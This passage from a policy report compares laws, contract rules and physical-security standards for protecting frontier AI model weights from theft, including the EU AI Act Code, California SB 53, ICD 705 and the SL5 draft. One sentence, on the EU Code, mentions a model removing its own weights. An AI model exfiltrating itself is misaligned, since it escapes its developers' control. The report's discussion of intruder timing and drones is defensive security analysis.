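If the minister brought the site under the rules and the landlord were responsible for the full set of duties, the landlord would need a written risk management programme covering cyber, personnel, supply chain, and physical or natural hazards. For each, it would have to identify the material risks, reduce them as far as reasonably practicable, and limit the damage if they occurred. For cyber risks, it would have to follow a recognised framework, such as the international standard ISO 27001 or the lowest maturity level of the Australian government's "Essential Eight" measures. Its board would have to approve an annual report to the regulator.

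The Act defines the impact of a hazard to include loss of confidentiality of information stored in the asset, so the programme covers theft from the start, unlike the old British test and the American definition of critical infrastructure.

### Critical workers and background checks

Australia's personnel rules are the most developed of the three. The responsible company must identify its "critical workers". A critical worker is an employee, intern, contractor or subcontractor who has access to or control over a critical component of the asset, and whose absence or compromise would stop the asset working properly or could significantly damage it. The company can give these workers access to critical components only after assessing them as suitable. It must also reduce the risk from malicious or careless staff, and from people who are leaving.

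A company may assess suitability through AusCheck, a government background-checking scheme that also vets airport and port workers. The check covers identity, criminal history and the right to work in Australia, and includes a security assessment by ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The company can use another method instead.

The ASIO assessment is the valuable part of an AusCheck background check because private firms cannot buy it elsewhere. The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. AusCheck shows that a government can provide that help to private infrastructure companies without giving every worker a full security clearance.

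But the definition of a critical worker is based on keeping the asset running, so it covers an engineer who can shut down the cooling. A technician who replaces failed storage drives could steal a checkpoint, but the theft would not disrupt the data centre, so a landlord could reasonably leave the technician off the list of critical workers. The developer's researchers, who have the easiest access to the weights, are not on the list either, because they work for the tenant. To protect weights, the rule would have to cover anyone who can read or remove them, regardless of employer.

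### Silent theft and "significant impact"

Australia sets two deadlines for reporting cyber incidents. A company has 12 hours to report an incident that has a significant impact on the asset's availability, meaning that it materially disrupts essential goods or services. It has 72 hours to report an incident that affects the asset in other ways, including the confidentiality of stored information. If the Act covered the invented site, its owner would have 12 hours to report a burst of hostile traffic that cut off essential services, but 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, even though that loss would be permanent.

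| | Britain (the Bill) | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a site in | 1 megawatt, or 10 if in-house | Size of the provider | Type of customer, or a minister's decision |
| Is the landlord regulated? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Must the landlord report copied weights if service continues? | Probably, if it knows and the impact is "significant" | Arguable, unless someone also breached physical access | No; within 72 hours if the minister brings the site in |
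| Is the developer regulated? | Probably not | Perhaps, as a cloud provider | Probably not |

A test based only on disruption would miss a theft of model weights that interrupted no service. Under the newer tests in all three regimes, a loss of confidentiality can matter even without an outage, so the wording is no longer the main obstacle to covering such thefts.

The larger problem is that the deadlines, like CIRCIA's, depend on the regulated company noticing the incident, which the landlord of a colocation site is badly placed to do. The landlord can see who enters and how much electricity each hall uses, but it usually can't see inside the tenant's encrypted traffic and would have trouble telling a stolen checkpoint from a routine backup. The developer has the logs that might reveal the theft, but in Britain and Australia it probably has no duty under these laws to report what it finds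 in them. Even with access to its own logs, Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's copying, and a 24-hour reporting deadline adds little after such a delay.

Legislators could fix part of this with two fairly small changes. They could put the reporting duty on whoever controls the weights as well as whoever owns the building, and they could count any unauthorised copying of a frontier model as significant, regardless of the number of users or hours affected. The EU's rule on physical access suggests a workable duty for the landlord. It requires a report when someone enters the building without authorisation, which a landlord can observe without knowing what the intruder took. The British Bill would require the landlord to warn affected customers about such an incident. It would not require a tenant that finds an intruder in its own network to warn the landlord, even though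 the intruder may have got in through the landlord's guards or technicians.

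## Laws and contracts that already require weight security

Rules for companies that lease out data centre space may not cover the theft of a tenant's model weights. A few newer laws apply directly to developers, and most of them mention weights explicitly. California and New York require developers to publish their own security plans and follow them. The European Union requires "adequate" security, and under its code of practice developers specify which attackers they intend to stop. Congress has told the Pentagon to include security requirements in its AI contracts.

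### Europe's duty of adequate security

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of these models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

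The article doesn't define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, in the preamble, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with both physical and digital access controls.

The Commission set out the detail in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said it would not sign.

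The security rules, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, start with a "Security Goal", the developer's statement of which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must account for what the developer's models can do now and will soon be able to do. The minimum is roughly OC3 in RAND's terms, though the Code doesn't specify how skilled the outsiders or insiders are. The goal has to cover foreign states only if the developer expects them to be a threat. The developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service is interested in it, but the wording leaves the initial judgement to the developer.

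The Code then lists measures for meeting the goal. Those for unreleased weights include:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and transport, with decryption only into temporary memory
- background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights, or to the systems that control that access
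- physical access to data centres only for people who need it, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices

The register deals well with the problem of forgotten checkpoints. The rule on background checks also improves on Australia's, because it applies to people who could read the weights rather than people who could stop the data centre working. But the Code binds only the developer. At a colocation site, the landlord's guards and technicians may not be the developer's contractors, so the developer would have to negotiate their checks in the lease.

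A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains why. Several measures, including outside security reviews and test attacks, apply only "as appropriate". A signatory can also phase in its defences as a model becomes more capable.

The Code sensibly ends the duty when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief who wants to misuse a model gains little from stealing one that is worse than what he could download for free. Given how quickly open models catch up, most closed models would probably become exempt within about a year of release.

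However, the exemption has no rule for comparing models with different strengths. A closed model could be worse than the best open model on average but more dangerous when used for hacking. The exemption also doesn't account for what old weights can reveal about a developer's training methods.

A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code expressly counts the removal of weights as such a breach, whether by a thief or by the model itself, and the report is due even if the theft hurts nobody and interrupts no service. This fills much of the gap left by the rules for landlords. As with the other reporting rules, though, the five days start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

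The AI Office also receives a report on each new model by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the Security Goal and the defences, and how closely they follow outside guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. The developer can redact its report only where national security law requires.

The biggest gap is models that a developer never sells. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Code covers a model's whole life, so a model intended for customers should be protected during training. But a developer that kept a model entirely for its own AI research could argue that the Act didn't cover that model. The SL5 Task Force worries most about this kind of model.

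The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that went on the market from that date. Models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict or recall a model. A regulation adopted in July 2026 postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk uses of AI but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged, according to the National Law Review.

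The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so a developer with weak security can probably expect questions well before a fine.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. The text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025).

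These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of the ten subjects it must describe is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but the natural reading includes the weights of a model that customers can use but not download.

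SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer could publish a framework that would stop only amateurs, and it would comply with this provision as long as it followed that framework. If it didn't, the state attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Voluntary promises such as Anthropic's therefore have some legal force in California.

This also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A developer can drop a commitment it finds too expensive, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also redact details to protect trade secrets or security, though it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. Some redaction is reasonable, since a complete account of a company's defences would help a thief, but redaction also means the public often can't tell a strong plan from a weak one.

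The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Paying it would cost a developer less than running a serious security programme, at least until fines for multiple violations added up.

California's incident reporting rule largely excludes the theft of model weights. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorised access to weights or their removal counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign state could copy a frontier model and use it secretly for years without the developer having to report the theft under this rule. By the time somebody was hurt, it might be very difficult to trace the injury to the stolen copy.

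The law's protection for whistleblowers may do more for weight security, because few outsiders could discover that a company isn't following its published framework. The protection covers employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which for this purpose also include weight thefts that damage property or cause its loss. A security engineer with good reason to believe that the company isn't following its framework can tell the attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate.

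The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law and almost the same words about weights. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but the definition still requires a death or injury. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

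The New York law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer can meet the filing requirement even if its weights are unprotected. New York could turn this into a security licence by also requiring developers to show that their weights are safe.

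### The Pentagon's contract rules

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and then to require its contractors to follow them. The section covers weights, source code, training data and methods (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It applies to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such systems, so it can cover cloud providers as well as developers.

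The framework must match security to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. It must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide security "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government's term for its military, intelligence and classified computer systems. Neither the EU nor the states require anything as demanding.

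The provision on insiders is narrow. The framework must address risks to and from "the workforce of the Department of Defense", but the people with the easiest access to a frontier model's weights work for its developer. The list of subjects isn't exhaustive, so the Pentagon could include contractors' staff. It would need to do so to cover someone like Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's files.

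As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework. Section 1513 required a progress update to Congress by 16 June but set no deadline for the framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026). The law firm also notes that the Pentagon's general certification scheme for contractors began with the fiscal 2020 defence act and was not final until autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, it would arrive in the early 2030s.

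It is also unclear how strict the NDAA's security requirements will be. Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this with a January strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which includes the line "speed wins", and suggest Congress may have to be persistent in its oversight. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, is more optimistic on this point, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely.

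Even a strict framework would protect the weights properly only if it covered every copy. If a developer sold the same model to the Pentagon and the public but heavily guarded only the Pentagon's copy, a thief would go after the commercial one. Section 1513 could be read to cover both, since it includes the components involved in developing a system. But it also directs the Pentagon to tailor its requirements narrowly to each contractor's work, which gives developers an argument for limiting them to the military copy.

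A company can also avoid the rules by giving up military work. Basumallik and colleagues mention a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms in February 2026. If such a dispute ended a developer's military contracts, its weights would lose this protection for reasons unrelated to security, even though they would be just as attractive to a foreign state.

A separate provision, section 6601, directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The guidance could help any developer, but none would have to follow it.

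### Two Biden-era measures and their replacements

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried two other ways to make security a condition for getting something AI companies wanted.

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of some model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, but exempted those less powerful than the best open model, much as the EU's Code later did. The rule also capped the number of chips that many data centres abroad could receive. Operators that wanted more could apply for approved status, which required them to meet cyber, physical and personnel security conditions.

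Most of these requirements never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It issued guidance about chips, then approved some large exports case by case. In November 2025, for example, it let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Conditions set this way can still protect weights at a particular site, but other operators can't read them in advance and build to them.

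In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions the government requiring the company to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government was controlling who could use a model, not how well Anthropic protected the weights.

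The other January 2025 measure was an executive order that offered federal land for AI data centres and attached security requirements. IFP, a think tank that wants faster construction, judged these requirements insufficient to protect American AI from theft by foreign adversaries. It proposed a bigger deal. The government would help companies get power and permits for very large sites, and the companies would invest in defences against foreign states in return. IFP argued that faster access to electricity could make up for the competitive disadvantage of that spending.

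President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one to speed up permits, which still offered federal land but set no comparable requirements for protecting weights. His AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The standards are meant for military and intelligence use, and the data centres are meant to resist attacks by the most capable states. NIST's voluntary draft on AI data centres addresses some of the same issues for a wider group of operators.

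IFP's bargain still seems promising, because developers need electricity and governments can help supply it. But it would apply only to new sites that need that help. A developer could train a model in a secure federal zone and then copy the weights to an ordinary data centre to serve customers, unless the conditions applied wherever the weights were held.

### Voluntary help from Washington

The Trump administration has mostly relied on cooperation since then. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, makes that access subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. These requirements protect the model during the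 government's review, but the order doesn't require developers to secure their own copies. It states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The same concern applies to the AI Office in Brussels, which will hold unredacted descriptions of many companies' defences.

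The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days later, offers developers more practical help. It told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies by early October. The government may share threat intelligence, help to vet staff, run joint test attacks and improve the security of data centres. The memorandum also ordered a plan for high-security government computing sites and a set of baseline AI security practices for national security agencies.

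This is much of the help a company would need against a foreign intelligence service. But a developer that refuses the help faces no penalty under the memorandum, and the companies with the weakest security may be the least willing to let the NSA look at it.

In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Act, a firmer measure that would require developers to give the NSA access to frontier models, including their weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports fines of at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance. The law firm considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. The bill is mainly about testing, and the NSA would have to give only voluntary guidance in return. If developers had to send the government complete copies of their weights, the bill might even increase the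 risk of theft, so it would need strict rules for transferring, storing and deleting those copies.

### A plan, a goal or a list of controls

The main laws compare as follows:

| Law | Who is bound | Protection required for weights | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Adequate"; signatories to the Code name the attackers | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Enforceable, except for older models until August 2027 |
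| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Whatever the developer's own plan promises | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers active in the state | Whatever the developer's own plan promises | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
| Section 1513 | Pentagon AI contractors and hosts | Depends on the risk; top tier similar to national security systems | Left to contract terms | Framework apparently unpublished |

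If a developer's security is at RAND's SL2, which is not meant to stop insiders, California has little to object to as long as the developer describes its security honestly and follows its plan. The same security would fall short of the EU's Code, which requires signatories to set a security goal that covers insiders. The Pentagon could refuse the developer a contract once it has written the rule.

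Requiring a plan is the easiest of the three approaches to legislate. The state doesn't have to decide how to secure a data centre, and the developer can change its methods as attacks change. This makes sense as a first step when nobody agrees on the right standard. But publishing a plan improves security only if someone can punish the developer for a bad one. Customers might do so when a product harms them directly, but much of the harm from stolen weights falls on other people.

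A goal requires more of the developer but still lets it choose its methods. American chemical regulation worked in a similar way, and inspectors checked the results. Under the European version, the developer also chooses much of the goal, which is a weakness. The AI Office therefore needs specialists who can tell a developer that its list of attackers is too short, or that its defences would not stop them. Without these specialists, the goal would work much like a requirement to publish a plan, though with a larger fine.

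Fixed controls are easier to check than goals. An inspector can see whether a register of copies exists or whether a contractor had a background check. But a list of controls can go out of date while companies continue to follow it. This matters less for buildings and staff, where good practice changes slowly, than for software and chips. A sensible law could fix the requirements for building access, vetting and records of copies, and set goals for software and chips.

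The sanction also has to address the risk of theft. A nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor whose guards are inadequate. The AI Office can seek a model's withdrawal from the market, and the lost sales might persuade the developer to improve its security, but the weights would remain on the same servers behind the same defences. An order to delete surplus copies or move the weights somewhere safer would reduce the risk directly, and the Office's power to require corrective measures may be broad enough to allow such an order.

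The EU may also be able to set a common minimum threat without passing another law. Article 55 lets developers rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If the standard specified the attackers that every frontier developer had to withstand, it would serve much the same purpose as the design-basis threat for nuclear plants.

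## Physical protection

Lawmakers would have many examples to copy if they set detailed requirements for building access. Nuclear operators, power companies and intelligence agencies have worked for decades on keeping people out of buildings, though their methods need some adjustment to protect a file of model weights.

### Detection, delay and response

The textbook method for protecting a site is to detect intruders with sensors, cameras and guards, slow them down with walls and locked doors, and try to get responders there before the intruders reach their goal.

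Delay counts only after detection. A steel door that takes an hour to cut through is no help if nobody notices the cutting, so the sensors should be outside the strongest barriers. Engineers summarise the whole system in one equation:

$P_E = P_I \times P_N$

$P_E$ is the system's effectiveness. $P_I$ is the probability of interruption, meaning that responders arrive in time to confront the intruder. $P_N$ is the probability of neutralisation, meaning that they then win the confrontation.

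Suppose that the sensors detect an intruder with probability 0.9, the intruder needs six minutes to get through the remaining barriers, and the guards arrive five minutes after the alarm. The guards will be in time whenever the alarm works, so $P_I$ is 0.9. If they stop the intruder in 80% of confrontations, effectiveness is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If the guards instead take fifteen minutes, they arrive nine minutes too late, and effectiveness is zero no matter how good the sensors and guards are.

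| Change to the site | Delay left after the alarm | Response time | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.72 |
| Better sensors (0.99) | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.79 |
| Slower guards | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 0 |
| Slower guards, ten more minutes of barriers | 16 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.72 |
| Sensors placed behind the first four minutes of barriers | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 |

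Real times vary, so a one-minute margin would sometimes fail. Nuclear plants also run mock attacks to test whether their guards would stop the attackers. But the example shows why a security rule that lists fences and cameras without specifying times can leave a site unprotected.

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies are building new training sites in more remote areas, including parts of Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, to be near power plants. Local police may be far away, so a five-minute response probably requires on-site guards.

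### When the target is a file

Guards can still catch a plutonium thief on the way out, but stolen data is lost once a copy leaves, even if the intruder is still inside. For timing a guard response, weight theft is therefore more like sabotage than ordinary theft. The time an intruder needs to escape helps the defender only if the intruder has to carry the copy out, in which case searches at the exit are worthwhile.

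The equation also understates the value of detection. An alarm that brings the guards too late has failed at a nuclear plant, but after a late alarm at a data centre, the developer can still replace its encryption keys, search the hall for anything the intruder left behind, and consider whether the weights were copied. The alarm might also be the only sign that they were.

Computer controls such as encrypted storage or limits on outgoing data can provide some of the delay. None of this works against an employee whose badge opens the door, because no alarm goes off. The main jobs of physical protection for weights are therefore to keep outsiders away from the machines and to leave reliable evidence when somebody gets through.

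### Metcalf and the power grid's rule

In 2013 an unknown attacker with a rifle disabled a large electrical substation at Metcalf, California. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* describes how the attack changed a debate about grid security that had been mostly about hackers. The grid's binding standards did not specifically require companies to protect their equipment from physical attack. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which writes those standards, to add such a requirement, and approved the result in *Order No. 802* (2014).

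The standard, CIP-014, has six steps:

1. The owner of transmission equipment works out which of its substations could destabilise the wider grid if an attacker damaged them.
2. An independent party checks that assessment.
3. If another company controls a critical site, the owner notifies it.
4. The owner or operator assesses the threats to each critical site and the site's weaknesses.
5. It writes and carries out a physical security plan.
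6. An outside reviewer examines the threat assessment and the plan.

The rule covers only large substations, those at 500 kilovolts or more and some between 200 and 499. In 2016 a rifle attack on a 69-kilovolt substation in Utah, too small to be covered, reportedly left 13,000 customers without power for up to eight hours. Excluding small sites is sensible in a standard meant to prevent cascading blackouts, but it would be a mistake for model weights because even a small backup store can hold a complete copy.

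The third step would be useful at rented AI sites, where the landlord may not know which hall holds a frontier model. Telling the landlord means that more people know where the weights are, but the landlord can hardly give that hall extra protection otherwise.

By February 2018, NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical sites and found no major failures. It had identified 19 compliance problems, two of which had led to fines, and was still reviewing 11. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the grid was probably more secure than five years earlier, though not necessarily as secure as the industry's own risk assessments required. It couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the standard and how much from the industry's reaction to the Metcalf attack.

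The weak point was the first step, in which companies assess which of their substations are critical. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, explains that companies did this inconsistently and sometimes lacked the technical studies to justify their decisions. On 10 September 2026, FERC (2026) approved a new version that specifies the assessment method in more detail and leaves the parts on threats, plans and outside review essentially unchanged. The revision took almost four years from FERC's original instruction, so a rule for AI would benefit from defining its critical sites clearly from the start. A definition such as "any site that holds a complete copy of the weights" would be much easier to apply than a test that requires simulating the power grid.

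CIP-014 doesn't specify what kind of attacker a substation's security plan must withstand, or set a minimum delay or response time. The industry's information-sharing centre agreed on a design-basis threat (a description of the attacker to defend against) in December 2015, but the centre has no role in enforcement. The substation's owner therefore decides much of what the plan must withstand, as an AI developer does under the European code.

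The typical remedies also reflect the shooting at Metcalf. Vendors now sell bulletproof shields for transformers and walls that block the view from outside. Inner doors and locks wouldn't have helped, because a gunman can fire from outside the site. At an AI data centre, shields and walls could protect the power supply and cooling, but they would do almost nothing to keep the weights secret.

NERC may soon have a larger role in data centres. In October 2026 it asked FERC for permission to register the owners and operators of large computing loads, according to the Troutman Energy Report. It is concerned with how these sites' electricity use affects the grid, not with the files on their computers.

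### How intelligence agencies build a secure room

Intelligence rules are closer to what weights need, because they protect secrets that an intruder can copy. The most sensitive American intelligence has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires all SCIFs to meet uniform standards.

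The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) requires a government accrediting official to approve a construction security plan before anyone awards a building contract. The official later accredits the finished room, and can accept a different construction method if it gives the same protection.

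The basic wall has three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation between them, and builders seal it from the true floor to the true ceiling. Stronger versions add steel mesh or plywood. The floor and ceiling must meet the same standard as the walls so that the room is fully enclosed. The room has one main door, and every outer door has an alarm. Ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches (about the size of a dinner plate) generally need bars or a grille.

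How quickly responders must answer an alarm depends on how the occupants store their secrets. In "closed storage", everything goes into an approved safe when nobody is there, and responders have 15 minutes. In "open storage", material stays out in the room, and responders have five minutes, or 15 if the site has "security in depth", meaning at least one outer layer of protection, such as a fenced compound with controlled gates.

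The specifications for many SCIFs abroad closely match delay to response time. The walls must resist forced entry for five minutes. Responders must arrive within five minutes if the secrets are in the open, or within 15 if they are in a safe, because the safe adds delay. A computing hall is more like open storage, since its machines run all night with the weights loaded and can't be locked in a safe at the end of the day.

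### How the SL5 draft adapts the rules

Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their draft SL5 standard on ICD 705. Any equipment with a network path to protected information has to be inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area built much like a SCIF. The main differences are:

| | ICD 705 specifications | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who accredits the site | Government official | The company's own security chief or site security manager |
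| Entrances | Vestibule where practical | Vestibule with interlocking doors at every entrance |
| Windows | As few as possible | None, unless safety codes require them |
| Alarm response, open storage | 5 minutes, or 15 with security in depth | 5 minutes |
| Alarm response, closed storage | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Radio shielding | Where a specialist finds it necessary | Required |

The SL5 draft uses vestibules to stop tailgating, in which an unauthorised person follows an authorised one through a door. The second set of doors stays locked until the first has closed and the system has checked who is inside. In a SCIF, vestibules mainly stop people outside from seeing or hearing what is going on.

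The draft's response times need more work because they conflict with their source. The draft sets a flat limit of five minutes and cites the government's documents. But the government's own rule extends the limit for open storage to 15 minutes at sites with outer layers of security, which the draft expects every site to have, so a developer could argue for either figure. At the site in the worked example, effectiveness would be 0.72 with a five-minute response and zero with a 15-minute one. A better rule would require responders to arrive before an intruder could get through the remaining barriers, and require each site to show that they can.

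Scale is also a problem, because many SCIFs are just offices or conference rooms. The specifications recommend that electricity enter at a single point and that builders keep all openings to a minimum. A large computing hall needs an enormous amount of cooling, and operators like to have several independent power supplies so that one failure doesn't stop the machines. Each extra cable or pipe needs another hole in the enclosure, so preventing outages can conflict with preventing theft. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 with additions specifically for AI data centres.

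They also leave open which parts of ICD 705 a site needs. A developer worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys could use fewer parts than one that also wants to stop sabotage or protect its research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, protects conversations, so it matters in an office where researchers discuss their methods but much less in a data hall full of noisy fans.

### Emanations security

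Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, sound and vibration, and causes small changes in the current on its power line. Someone nearby with sensitive instruments may be able to use these signals to learn something about what the equipment is processing. Emanations security, which governments call TEMPEST, reduces the risk with shielding, filtered power, careful cabling and distance.

FAI found that data centre security standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations, except for classified work. The SL5 draft would require each Red Zone to have radio shielding, a separately conditioned power supply and a ban on wireless devices. The racks that handle the most important weights would get a second layer of shielding.

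Outsiders can't easily judge whether all of this is necessary. A faint signal seems a poor way to steal a file of several terabytes, but it could more easily leak the encryption keys that protect the file. A key is often only 32 bytes long, and losing one can expose everything it encrypts. This suggests shielding the equipment that handles keys first, and shielding whole buildings only if there is evidence that they need it. However, much of the relevant evidence is probably classified, and SL5 is supposed to stop the states that know most about these techniques.

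The government's approach to shielding is more flexible than the draft's. A certified specialist reviews each SCIF and recommends shielding if signals would be too strong at the edge of the area the site controls. A remote data centre surrounded by a lot of its own land might therefore need less shielding than an office in a city. But the specialist can consult classified information about threats, which a private developer usually can't see. Thiergart and colleagues list two open questions that government specialists could help a great deal with: how strong the shielding must be, and whether the most sensitive machines need their own racks, rooms or buildings.

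### Ordinary commercial practice

A good commercial data centre already has fences, guards, cameras, badge readers and often vestibules, but usually no one has specified which attacker these measures must defeat or how fast the response must be.

In 2026 the Security Industry Association, an American trade group, published *Data Center Security Principles*. Its 12 principles include using several layers of defence, giving each person the minimum access and basing spending on formal risk assessments. The principles are sound, but an operator could follow all 12 even if its guards took 15 minutes to reach the site of an alarm. The association describes them as a foundation and plans more detailed guidance.

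One of the principles is "proportionate security friction", which means adding no more inconvenience than a risk justifies and keeping the customer's experience as smooth as possible. This is reasonable for a building where hundreds of customers visit their own servers. But a hall that holds frontier weights should have few visitors, so its owner may prefer a slow, inconvenient entrance.

More detailed standards exist. In Security Systems News' *Data centers under siege*, Jim Black, a Microsoft security architect who chairs the association's data centre board, mentioned one with 45 pages on security. He said that many operators have never seen those pages and that "most providers don't even know what the standards are". He also thinks physical security standards are far behind those for cybersecurity.

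The industry's best-known rating, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, sorts data centres into four tiers, with Tier 4 the most resilient. It covers physical security alongside power, cooling and cabling, but the rating is about whether the site keeps running. A Tier 4 certificate is therefore weak evidence that a spy couldn't get in, though customers can easily misread it as strong evidence.

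### Neighbours, builders and drones

Several of these rules are harder to meet in a shared building. Under the ICD 705 specifications, planners are to identify the building's other occupants and its neighbours. Utilities that serve other parts of the building may not run through a SCIF without special approval. A site that relies on the landlord's door controls or alarms for its defence needs a formal agreement about them. At a colocation site, the developer's hall may share power, cooling and fire protection with other tenants. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet decided how fully Red Zones must separate these systems.

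Construction is another gap because workers know what is behind the walls and have time to hide something there. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center recommends using American companies and citizens to build SCIFs in the United States, and suggests identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches. In the most dangerous countries, only Americans with Top Secret clearances may do the finishing work, such as closing up the walls.

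A large AI site can employ thousands of builders on a tight schedule, so getting security clearances for all of them is unrealistic. A developer could apply the strict rules only to the halls that will hold weights, and only once the walls start to close. It could also copy the rule for renovations, which requires barriers between builders and the part of the site already in use. That would suit AI campuses, where one hall is often running while the next is under construction.

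Technicians and outside vendors must keep entering the site for repairs after construction ends, and strong walls don't stop people the guards have let in. Protection then depends on whom the company admits and who watches them.

Drones get around much of the outer security. A fence with controlled gates may allow a SCIF ten more minutes of response time, because it makes an intruder easier to detect. A drone can fly over the fence, and nobody will notice it unless the site monitors the sky. Black expects AI to help distinguish a hobbyist's drone from a coordinated threat. But detection is only the first step, and American law generally doesn't allow private companies to jam drones or shoot them down. They can do little more than call the authorities, so the site has to rely on its walls, roof and shielding. After the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, operators also have to consider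 drones that carry explosives.

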